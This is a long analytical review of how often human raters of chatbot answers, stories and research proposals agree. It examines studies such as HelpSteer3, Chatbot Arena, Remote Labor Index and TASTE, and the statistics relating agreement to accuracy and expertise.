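A 2024 study used the same five qualities on a much more varied set, which included stories by people on Reddit and by weaker models from 2023. Its averaged ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.27 for averages of five readers in the new study. If the 0.60 also refers to averages of five readers, the reliability of a single reader fell from 0.23 to 0.07. Halving the spread of quality would produce almost exactly this drop. The match may be a coincidence, because readers in the 2024 study scored stories one at a time, while readers in the new study had to choose between two, even when they had no preference.

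The 2026 paper attributes the disagreement to taste, and cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as a sign that they could agree when the difference was clear. This is weak evidence, because seven readers choosing at random would all agree on one pair in 64 on average, or about one of the 60 pairs.

Other recent results are less clear. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labeled each reply in a conversation. Agreement was highest on two baselines, random replies and GPT-4 rephrasings, and about the same across all the other models. If better models always drew more disagreement, agreement should have varied among those other models too. But people labeled replies one at a time, so this result is weak evidence of how often they would agree when comparing two good replies.

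*Remote Labor Index* (2025) shows how agreement can be high simply because most of the work is poor. It tested AI agents on freelance projects such as videos, floor plans and web games. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a reasonable client would accept the result. No agent at the time succeeded on more than 2.5% of projects, so nearly every decision was a rejection. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time. When evaluators chose which of two AI deliverables was closer to acceptable, or called them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases. As agents improve, more of their work will be borderline, so agreement about acceptance should fall even if evaluators judge as well as before.

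A fall in agreement could also mean that raters have become less attentive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide some evidence against this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and included only models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in each match-up would have drifted towards half. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, that share showed no trend.

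### When the difference is hard to find

*Remote Labor Index* also predicts that agreement about acceptance will fall because more complex deliverables are harder to check. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes to accept or reject a piece of work and 30 minutes to compare two. The paper suggests longer evaluations and more experienced evaluators. Whether extra time raises agreement depends on what evaluators do when they miss a flaw.

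Suppose one of two answers has a serious flaw, and each rater independently notices it with probability n. Raters who notice the flaw choose the sound answer. If the answers otherwise look equally good, the rest choose at random, so a rater is correct with probability ½ + ½n, and two raters agree with probability ½ + ½n². But if the flawed answer is better written, the raters who miss the flaw may all choose that answer. If they all do, a rater is correct with probability n, and two raters agree with probability n² + (1 − n)².

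| Raters who notice the flaw | Answers look equal: accuracy | Answers look equal: agreement | Flawed answer looks better: accuracy | Flawed answer looks better: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 51% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 91% | 90% | 82% |

In the last two columns, extra time raises the share of raters who find the flaw from a tenth to half, yet agreement falls from 82% to 50%. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that the extra time made judgment worse. Any test of how time, length or access to sources affects judgment therefore needs items with a known answer.

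There is some evidence that people miss flaws in ordinary comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the voting website, compared users' votes with experts' judgments on a sample of answers. Users agreed with experts somewhat less often than experts agreed with one another. The paper attributes most of the difference to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Perhaps they had overlooked something in about a third of the disagreements, but they may also have deferred to a confident explanation. Without an answer key, we can't tell how many of the changes would have been improvements.

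The same paper reports a small experiment with an answer key, although the judge was GPT-4 and not a person. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4 mistook a wrong solution to a math problem for a right one in 14 of 20 trials. It did so 6 times when told to work through the problem before grading, and 3 times when given a solution it had already produced separately as a reference. In at least some cases, GPT-4 could solve the problem by itself but was misled by the solutions it had to grade.

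A language-model judge can be more consistent on mathematics than on writing and still accept wrong solutions. In a related test, when the researchers reversed the order of the answers, a judge gave the same verdict on 86% of mathematics comparisons but only 42% of writing comparisons.

### Differences between types of task

The largest dataset that reports agreement by task seems to show almost no difference between stories and code or mathematics, although people might be expected to agree more about code and mathematics because code can fail and a calculation can be wrong. That dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains comparisons from more than 6,400 people, with three to five raters for each of about 40,000 pairs. Raters chose one of six answers, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Specialists judged the science and programming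 items.

| Type of task | Pairs | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |

These values are so high and so similar because Wang and colleagues calculated them after removing disagreement. For each pair, they kept the three judgments closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. With five raters and only two possible answers, three raters would always match, even if all five answered at random. The effect is weaker with six possible answers, but the kappas still reflect the filtering as much as the raters' judgments, so they can't be used to tell whether people originally agreed more about code than about general requests.

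The lower figure for other languages is a small example of restriction of range. If raters made errors of the same size on these requests as on general ones, the narrower spread of preferences would by itself reduce kappa from 0.896 to about 0.85. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the narrower spread. The requests may have been easier, leaving less difference between the models, or the company that supplied raters for the other three groups may have trained them to give stronger judgments.

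Smaller studies without this kind of filtering do find differences. Huang and colleagues found that people comparing legal work agreed far more often about drafted documents than about legal analysis. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored work on several tasks. Their scores correlated most strongly for image generation, where the image had to match a given target, and less strongly for two open-ended tasks. An external standard seems to help because it tells raters what to look for.

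Agreement also depends on the question, even with the same texts and raters. The seven readers of short stories agreed 59.2% of the time about which story showed more empathy, but only 52.1% about which was more complex. Complexity sounds more objective than empathy, so it is risky to guess from a quality's name how much people will agree about it.

### Comparing answers or scoring them

Researchers often prefer comparisons to scores because people use scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this with 150 Chinese paintings and 15 experts. Five experts judged each of three categories of painting on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's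 W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, equivalent to average correlations between two experts' rankings of about 0.74 and 0.62.

Each expert judged each painting in about 24 comparisons per quality, but scored it only once per quality. A ranking built from more judgments should contain less noise, whatever the format. Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments and report that comparisons kept their advantage.

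*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found no such advantage for chatbot answers. In the study, 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of answers both by comparing them directly and, at a different time, by scoring each answer separately. Weighted kappa was 0.40 for the direct comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the scores. The two studies' results may differ because Zhao and colleagues examined whole rankings, in which the errors of many comparisons partly cancel, while Dsouza and Kovatchev examined single verdicts.

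Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format usually didn't in the other. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. But only two people judged each pair, so many strong disagreements would be due to chance and wouldn't recur even if the same people repeated the task in the same format.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared preferences inferred from people's scores with direct comparisons of the same 500 pairs. The two conflicted about 60% of the time. In 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a preference, while in only 14.2% did the two formats give opposite preferences. The conflicting pairs were closer in perceived quality than the others.

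Much of this conflict between scores and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement among people who all used comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By that rule, one person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Under the same rule, scores and comparisons matched about as often, at 63%.

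The evaluation format still affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often the selected answers beat those of a reference model. When people compared the answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons had a clear advantage, raising the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, against 5.3 for the one trained on scores. When people scored the answers separately, it had no advantage, raising the win rate by 4.3 points, against 5.0.

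Separate judgments also shift more over time. Chatbot Arena lets voters say that both answers are bad, which requires a standard for what is acceptable. Chen and colleagues found that the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. The share also rose within individual users' votes, so the change was not just due to stricter new users joining. Two raters who judge an answer a year apart may therefore disagree about whether it is acceptable, even if they would have agreed on the same day.

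## Do experts agree more than non-experts?

Experts agree with one another more than non-experts do in some studies but not in others. In one experiment on a complex, only partly structured problem, experts' judgments were closer together than novices'. But when journal editors and junior researchers judged the same research ideas, agreement was low in both groups and almost equal, and OpenAI's unscreened contractors agreed more often than its screened ones. Expertise can also lower agreement while making each judgment more accurate, so a developer can't tell from agreement rates alone whether experts were worth their fees.

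### Einhorn's condition and Shanteau's answer

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is a necessary condition of expertise. In his example, a pathologist reading a biopsy slide has to pick out the relevant features, measure them, and combine them into a verdict. Einhorn expected real experts to do all of this in similar ways. If two specialists report different degrees of severity for the same slide, at least one of them is mistaken.

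When two raters choose between two options, one of which is right, their disagreement rate limits how accurate they can be. Exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Experts who agree on 73% of comparisons can't be right on more than 86.5% of them on average, and experts who agree on 56% can't be right on more than 78%. The limit holds whatever the cause of the disagreement. Agreement doesn't show that raters are right, since both may be wrong, and the limit doesn't apply where there is no right answer.

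In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why psychologists who studied decisions had found experts biased and prone to error, while cognitive scientists had found them better than novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of experts. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in stable domains such as physics.

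In Shanteau's theory, competence requires knowledge, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills and good decision strategies, as well as a suitable task. Experts tend to do well when the thing they judge doesn't change, when similar problems recur and can be broken into parts, when they find out how earlier decisions turned out, and when they agree with other experts about what they are looking at. On this view, disagreement among clinical psychologists may come from the task, and hiring better psychologists may not reduce it much. But by Einhorn's arithmetic, if their questions have right answers and they often disagree, they are often wrong.

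Shanteau and David Weiss later proposed assessing each expert individually, by whether they distinguish between different cases and judge similar ones consistently. This avoids penalising a good judge for having bad colleagues. But a rater who knew nothing about the subject would also meet this standard by always picking the longer of two answers.

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared wine judges with professionals in medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In all seven fields, people agreed with their own earlier judgments more than with one another's, as expected, since self-agreement limits agreement between people. Wine judges did substantially worse than the other professionals on both kinds of agreement, and Ashton found little support for regarding them as experts. This fits Shanteau's account,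 since a wine judge has no later outcome to check a score against.

Experts can agree closely even when they forecast unstable things, such as economies and the performance of football teams. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The economic and sports forecasters may agree because they work from the same published figures, in which case their agreement is little evidence of their accuracy.

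*The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* predicts more specifically that experts should have the largest advantage on moderately structured problems and the smallest at either extreme. Presumably novices can follow the procedure when a problem is fully specified, and knowledge gives little guidance when a problem has hardly any structure. In an experiment on a moderately ill-structured problem, experts consulted fewer but more diagnostic pieces of information than novices and evaluated non-numerical information more consistently. Their judgments were also more accurate and more tightly clustered, as Einhorn would expect.

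Rating model outputs meets some of Shanteau's conditions. The texts don't change, and a rater may compare hundreds of pairs. But feedback on quality is rare. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience produces expertise only when people get immediate and accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. A rater who prefers one answer about a tax return seldom learns whether the advice would have worked. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters regular feedback, but it compared their ratings with the researchers' own. This teaches raters to agree with the researchers, which improves their judgment only to the extent that the researchers' judgment is good.

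### Researchers, trained raters and the public

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters without such training preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the finished model wrote summaries that the raters considered good but the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined quality by their own judgment and trained raters to match it. On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

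The two rates leave out agreement among the raters themselves, which is needed to tell whether two groups apply the same standard. Write E for the agreement rate among experts, N for the rate among non-experts, and B for the rate between an expert and a non-expert. If each group's average leaning takes the place of a single rater's leaning in the earlier formula for agreement, then in the long run

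2B − 1 ≤ √[(2E − 1)(2N − 1)].

The two sides are equal when both groups lean the same way on every pair, even if one group's leanings are uniformly stronger. Suppose experts agree with each other 80% of the time and non-experts 70%. If both groups shared a standard, an expert and a non-expert would agree 74.5% of the time. If they agreed only 60% of the time, the groups would be judging by different standards, and adding more non-experts would not bring the result closer to the experts' view.

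In the summarization project, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as did researchers. Agreement between the two groups should therefore be at most about 73%, but it was 77%. Either the uncertainty in the researchers' rate or differences between the sets of comparisons would be enough to explain the excess. The training was meant to teach raters the researchers' standard, and there is no sign that they applied a different one.

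*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared an "expert group" of highly educated in-house raters, who had gone through several rounds of training, with members of the public from outside the company. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers by one model, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a tie.

The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other chose an answer, so most of their disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter. Yan and colleagues also report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite verdicts "when only considering" pairs with a preference. Those figures don't add up to 100%, so they must still include pairs that one group called a tie. When both groups chose an answer, they chose the same one about 92%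 of the time (77 out of 83.5).

Yan and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed within the trained group or within the public group, so their data can't show whether training raised agreement. They had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the trained group on 64% of these and the public on 44%. The trained raters may have caught errors that the public missed, or GPT-4 may share the taste of people trained to rate chatbots. We can't tell which without an answer key.

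The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues provide a weaker test of expertise, because the screened and unscreened groups did the same kind of paid work. Comparing them shows the effect of one company's selection procedure rather than of specialist knowledge. Contractors who had taken no screening test agreed with each other about five percentage points more often than those who had passed one. The two groups preferred the newly trained models to GPT-3 about equally often.

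### Editors and junior researchers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, ran the most direct comparison of senior and junior judges. They turned 120 published management articles into short pitches containing only the research question and theoretical framing. Raters placed each pitch in one of four tiers, from exceptional to limited, without seeing the journal's name. The correct tier was that of the journal that published the article. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

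The senior panel consisted of journal editors and editorial board members, and the junior panel of doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty.

| | Senior panel | Junior panel |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 48 | 174 |
| Average ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority, ties left out | 41.6% | 40.8% |
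| Same, with junior panels cut to the senior panel's size | 41.6% | 36.1% |

Both kappas are close to zero, and the gap between them is too small to mean much. The senior raters were 4.5 points more accurate, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points even if we treat every rating as independent. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which editors were accurate. The juniors may also have tried harder. Gong and colleagues dropped juniors who spent less than a minute per pitch but kept all the seniors. The typical junior spent roughly three minutes on each pitch, compared with two for the typical senior.

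The kappa of 0.047 makes the editors look more divided than they were, because it counts "exceptional" versus "strong" as complete disagreement, the same as "exceptional" versus "limited". Krippendorff's alpha, calculated to take the order of the tiers into account, was 0.307. The editors shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. If we treat 0.307 as a reliability, the normal model predicts that two editors comparing two random pitches would prefer the same one about 60% of the time, almost the same as for reviewers of whole manuscripts.

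Low accuracy is enough to explain the low kappa. If two raters are each right 36.2% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three tiers, they will agree on 26.7% of pitches, for a kappa of 0.02. The editors agreed slightly more than that, so their ratings had a little more in common than their accuracy explains.

It's less clear why the editors were so often wrong. Gong and colleagues had removed the methods and results, which help determine where an article appears. An editor who saw promise in an idea would count as wrong if the study then tested it badly. Even so, the pitches contained more information about the tiers than the editors used. A small language model trained on 4,479 other pitches, each labeled with its journal's tier, was right 59.2% of the time.

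The model could have learned during training which topics and phrases are common in which journals, rather than what Gong and colleagues call scientific taste. They argue that it can't be relying on superficial cues because the same model scored near chance before training, but it could have learned those cues in training. If so, its score of 59.2% would be a poor standard for human judgment of ideas, since the editors were asked how good each idea was. Eleven leading models from March 2026, which were given written criteria but no such training, averaged 31.1%, about the same as one junior researcher.

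### How better judgment can lower agreement

Suppose that the quality of an answer is the sum of three independent and equally important parts: style, accuracy and completeness. Suppose also that novices notice only style and all perceive it the same way. They then always agree with each other, but under the normal model they choose the better answer 70% of the time.

Two experts notice all three parts, but one gives accuracy double weight and the other gives completeness double weight. They agree on only 81% of pairs, but each chooses the better answer 89% of the time.

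| | Agreement | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, who see only style | 100% | 70% |
| Experts, who see everything but weigh it differently | 81% | 89% |

The novices agreed more, so a company that chose its raters by agreement would keep them instead of the experts. The experts are still within Einhorn's limit, which allows an average accuracy of up to 91% at their rate of agreement. His condition rules out high accuracy combined with frequent disagreement, but it allows agreement to fall as people learn to see more.

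Experts with different jobs may also express the same opinion more or less strongly. Brauer and colleagues (2004) distinguish experts who judge how a thing's features work together from those who explain the features to other people. The first kind gave more extreme evaluations. A critic and a teacher comparing two essays may prefer the same one, but the critic may call it "much better" and the teacher "slightly better". Measured agreement would then depend on whether the scale records strength of preference.

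It is hard to learn what weights experts use by asking them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026) studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, first using only their professional background, then adding the criteria they said they applied. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one.

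Lin and colleagues suggest that part of expert judgment is tacit, so experts can't put it into words. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. A third possibility is that the method used to edit the model handles rules badly, since it was developed for changing facts and the model was small.

When these experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that standards change over time. But all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have involved as few as eight scores. No score moved by more than a point, so the ranking of the proposals may also have changed much less than the scores did.

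A researcher can tell different weights from inconsistency by asking experts to compare the answers on style, accuracy and completeness separately before giving an overall verdict. The two experts in the example would agree on each criterion and disagree only on the verdict, while careless raters would disagree on individual criteria too. Repeating the comparisons also helps, because people with stable weights will make the same choice again.

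Neither test shows which group judges better. The novices in the example would agree on style and repeat every choice, but still be wrong on 30% of pairs. To compare accuracy, a researcher needs both groups to judge the same items and an independent way to check their judgments, such as an error planted in one of the answers or a later outcome. Unlike Yan and colleagues' comparison, Gong and colleagues' study has this design, though journal tier is a debatable outcome.

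### When expert labels are worth the price

If both groups' accuracy is known, the information per label shows roughly how many non-expert labels provide as much information as one expert label. The table assumes that the comparisons have right answers, that raters make mistakes independently, and that each pair is labeled only once.

| Expert is right | Non-expert is right | Non-expert labels that carry as much information as one expert label |
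|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 60% | 4.1 |
| 65% | 55% | 9.1 |

The expert has a ten-point advantage in every row, but that advantage is worth far more on hard comparisons, where non-experts are close to guessing. On easy comparisons, a specialist who charges five times as much as an ordinary rater is not worth the price. The same calculation for the four-tier research pitches gives 0.044 bit for a senior rating and 0.016 bit for a junior one, so one senior rating is worth about 2.7 junior ratings. That ratio is very uncertain because the difference in accuracy between senior and junior raters could be due to chance.

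Experts are hardest to replace when ordinary raters are worse than chance. Suppose raters compare two medical answers, a fluent one that recommends the wrong dose and a plainer one that is correct, and only 40% of ordinary raters choose the correct one. A majority vote of 101 such raters would pick the wrong answer about 98% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. A single pharmacist who catches the error 80% of the time would be more accurate than a panel of these raters of any size.

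Broomell and Budescu point out that when experts' judgments correlate very highly, each further opinion adds almost nothing. That is a reason to spend money on more items or a different kind of specialist rather than a second opinion from the same profession.

Training non-experts is sometimes cheaper than hiring experts. Stiennon and colleagues trained hired raters to judge summaries, and the raters agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This works if the people who set the standard can explain it well enough for others to apply it. A pharmacist's knowledge of doses would take longer to teach than a view of what makes a good summary.

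For judgments of taste, experts may be the wrong annotators, whatever they charge. If a model is meant to write poems that ordinary readers enjoy, a panel of poets may agree closely and still move it away from what those readers like. Before spending much money, a company can have several specialists and several intended users judge a few hundred pairs, then use the formula for agreement between groups to check whether the two groups prefer the same things. If the task also has right answers, planting known errors in some of the pairs would show how much more often the specialists find them.

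## Why do raters disagree, and how much of it can be repaired?

Raters disagree because they overlook things, understand the task differently, or want different things from an answer. Mistakes are the easiest to repair, but they may account for only a minority of disagreements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded AI safety researchers discussing research proposals they had scored differently. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreadings, unclear text or gaps in knowledge, and 44% from different expectations or priorities. Discussion and filtering can raise the agreement rate considerably. But a higher rate doesn't always mean better judgment, and in two experiments, training only on the labels that seemed most reliable brought no clear benefit.

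### Error or real difference

Many methods for cleaning up labels assume that each item has one correct answer and that disagreement hides it. They include taking a majority vote, asking another rater to break ties, and dropping the items that divided raters. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement is often informative, because it can show that the material is ambiguous or that people reasonably interpret it in different ways. Many researchers have since tried to preserve disagreement instead of removing it.

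Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement is a mistake depends on the task. If raters count how often a name appears in a document and get different numbers, someone has miscounted. If they label what an image shows, guidelines settle most cases, but some images are ambiguous. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and no guideline can fully define the concept. Kraus and Kroll would correct disagreement about the count and keep disagreement about the remark, though they note that tired or careless raters add errors to every kind of task. A comparison of two chatbot answers can involve all three kinds of judgment, since one answer may contain a wrong date, rest on one reading of an ambiguous request, and have a tone that only some people like.

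Stricter rules can make raters agree by changing the question they answer. Kraus and Kroll describe a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. After much effort, the researchers got their raters to agree. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, and few viewers would accept that.

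Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for real differences behind disagreement in Malaysia. They give the example of the country's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts on topics where background might matter. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one of the same answers. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other accepted answers.

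This is a good reason to be wary of forced choices, since two people who find both answers acceptable may still pick different ones. But the 79% is weak evidence that people's backgrounds explain their choices. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted that share at random, each answer would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. Participants' written reasons for their choices are better evidence of real differences.

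### What divides raters of chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two large preference datasets. They looked only at pairs with diverging preferences, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They drew up ten possible causes from a sample of 100 such pairs in each dataset, and then three of them labeled the causes in 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100%.

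| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
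| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. In one typical pair, both responses answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, but one takes 356 words and the other 53, so raters might reasonably differ.

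But many pairs differ noticeably in length, including pairs on which everyone agreed. Zhang and colleagues labeled only the pairs that divided raters, so their figures can't show that differences in length are more common there. The figures also can't show whether a rater who chose the short answer would do so again. Identifying the causes is also partly a matter of judgment. When the three researchers labeled the same pairs, their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

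If the table is roughly right, more careful raters might settle some of the disagreements about errors, and clearer prompts would settle some of those about meaning. Neither would help when raters want answers of different lengths. Rewriting vague prompts could also remove useful information, because real users send vague requests, and disagreement over such a request may be a sign that the model should ask what the user meant.

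### A clear winner where people are divided

Ordinary reward models make poor use of this information. Zhang and colleagues trained several on the two datasets and measured the gap between the scores each model gave to the two answers in a pair. One model, trained on the raters' combined scores, predicted helpfulness on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed and 1.22 where they were divided. The gap was 1.34 where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

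Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models score divided pairs much like agreed ones. The comparison needs a baseline, because the lead is always measured in favour of the higher-scoring answer and so can't be negative. Even when most raters had called a tie, this reward model gave one answer an average lead of 0.86. The lead on divided pairs was about halfway between the leads for ties and for agreement, so the model scored divided pairs differently from agreed ones, but not by much.

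A language model trained with such a reward model learns to write in a style that one group of raters liked, even if another group disliked it just as strongly. Using every rater's label instead of a combined one did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

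The same problem arises when a language model is used to evaluate other models. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick a winner even where people are divided. They often give a model lower scores for asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, or for declining when some users would think it should, even though a developer may want that behavior.

### Ten researchers and 135 research proposals

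TASTE gives a closer view of disagreement, because its raters discussed their reasons and then judged again. It is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell good research proposals from poor ones. To build it, Baig and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field, and four of them judged each set of proposals.

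The researchers first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They scored each one from 1, typical of a language model, to 5, comparable to the work of a full-time AI safety researcher. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each set. Then they met in pairs for about four minutes per proposal, discussed their disagreements, and separately revised their scores and confidence.

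Baig and colleagues measured agreement after discussion by comparing each researcher with the two who had judged the same proposals in a different discussion, not with the researcher's own discussion partner. Two people who merely persuaded each other would therefore show no gain on this measure.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair, before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
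| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of judgments, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, and the fall to 49% is small enough to be due to chance. Agreement was clear only when a researcher was still strongly confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, but that rise reflects both discussion and dropping more than four-fifths of the comparisons.

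The 68% is also uncertain. It rests on 58 comparisons, so the 95% interval is about 56% to 80% even if all of them are independent. One researcher's confident judgments account for 30 of the 58. That researcher agreed with others 59% of the time over all judgments before discussion, and 62% of the time over confident ones afterwards. Most of the improvement came from six other researchers with two to eight comparisons each.

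Discussion may have corrected mistakes, but only in the judgments where people ended up confident. It may also have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were open to dispute. Someone who hears a good objection can keep the same score but report less confidence. Agreement would then rise among the confident judgments and fall among the rest, with no overall change, which is close to what the table shows. That would help a developer choose which labels to trust, but it wouldn't mean the researchers had become better judges.

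Baig and colleagues compared discussion with averaging the two partners' original scores. When the original judgments were strongly confident, agreement with the other pair was 57% after averaging and 68% after discussion. They conclude that discussion adds something the original scores did not contain. The gap is in the direction they expected, but with 44 comparisons on one side and 58 on the other, it could be due to chance.

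### Why 77% describes a selection

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and other researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate doesn't measure how often AI safety researchers agree about research proposals in general, because Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances.

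Selecting pairs by the size of the gap that one rater sees will raise agreement even if nobody judges any better. The normal model shows by how much. Let ρ be the reliability of one rater, and let d be the gap that the first rater perceives, in standard deviations. The chance that a second rater prefers the same answer is

Φ(ρd / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For raters who agree on 73% of all pairs, ρ is 0.66. When the first rater sees a gap of half a standard deviation, the second agrees 67% of the time. With a gap of one standard deviation, the second agrees 81% of the time, and with two, 96%. A researcher could therefore publish almost any rate in this range from the same raters, depending on which pairs to keep.

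For confident judgments after discussion, requiring a gap of two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% when the proposals answered the same question, and from 64% to 79% when they answered different questions. The 83% comes from only 18 comparisons, so its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 94%. Among judgments with weak or medium confidence, a large gap made almost no difference, and agreement stayed between 45% and 56%. The formula gives a similar result. Raters who agree only 53% of the time have a reliability of about 0.09, so even a gap of two standard deviations would raise agreement to at most 58%.

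The 77% also depends on how Baig and colleagues estimated it. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different questions, and often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. They therefore picked one of the other researchers' scores at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten appearances.

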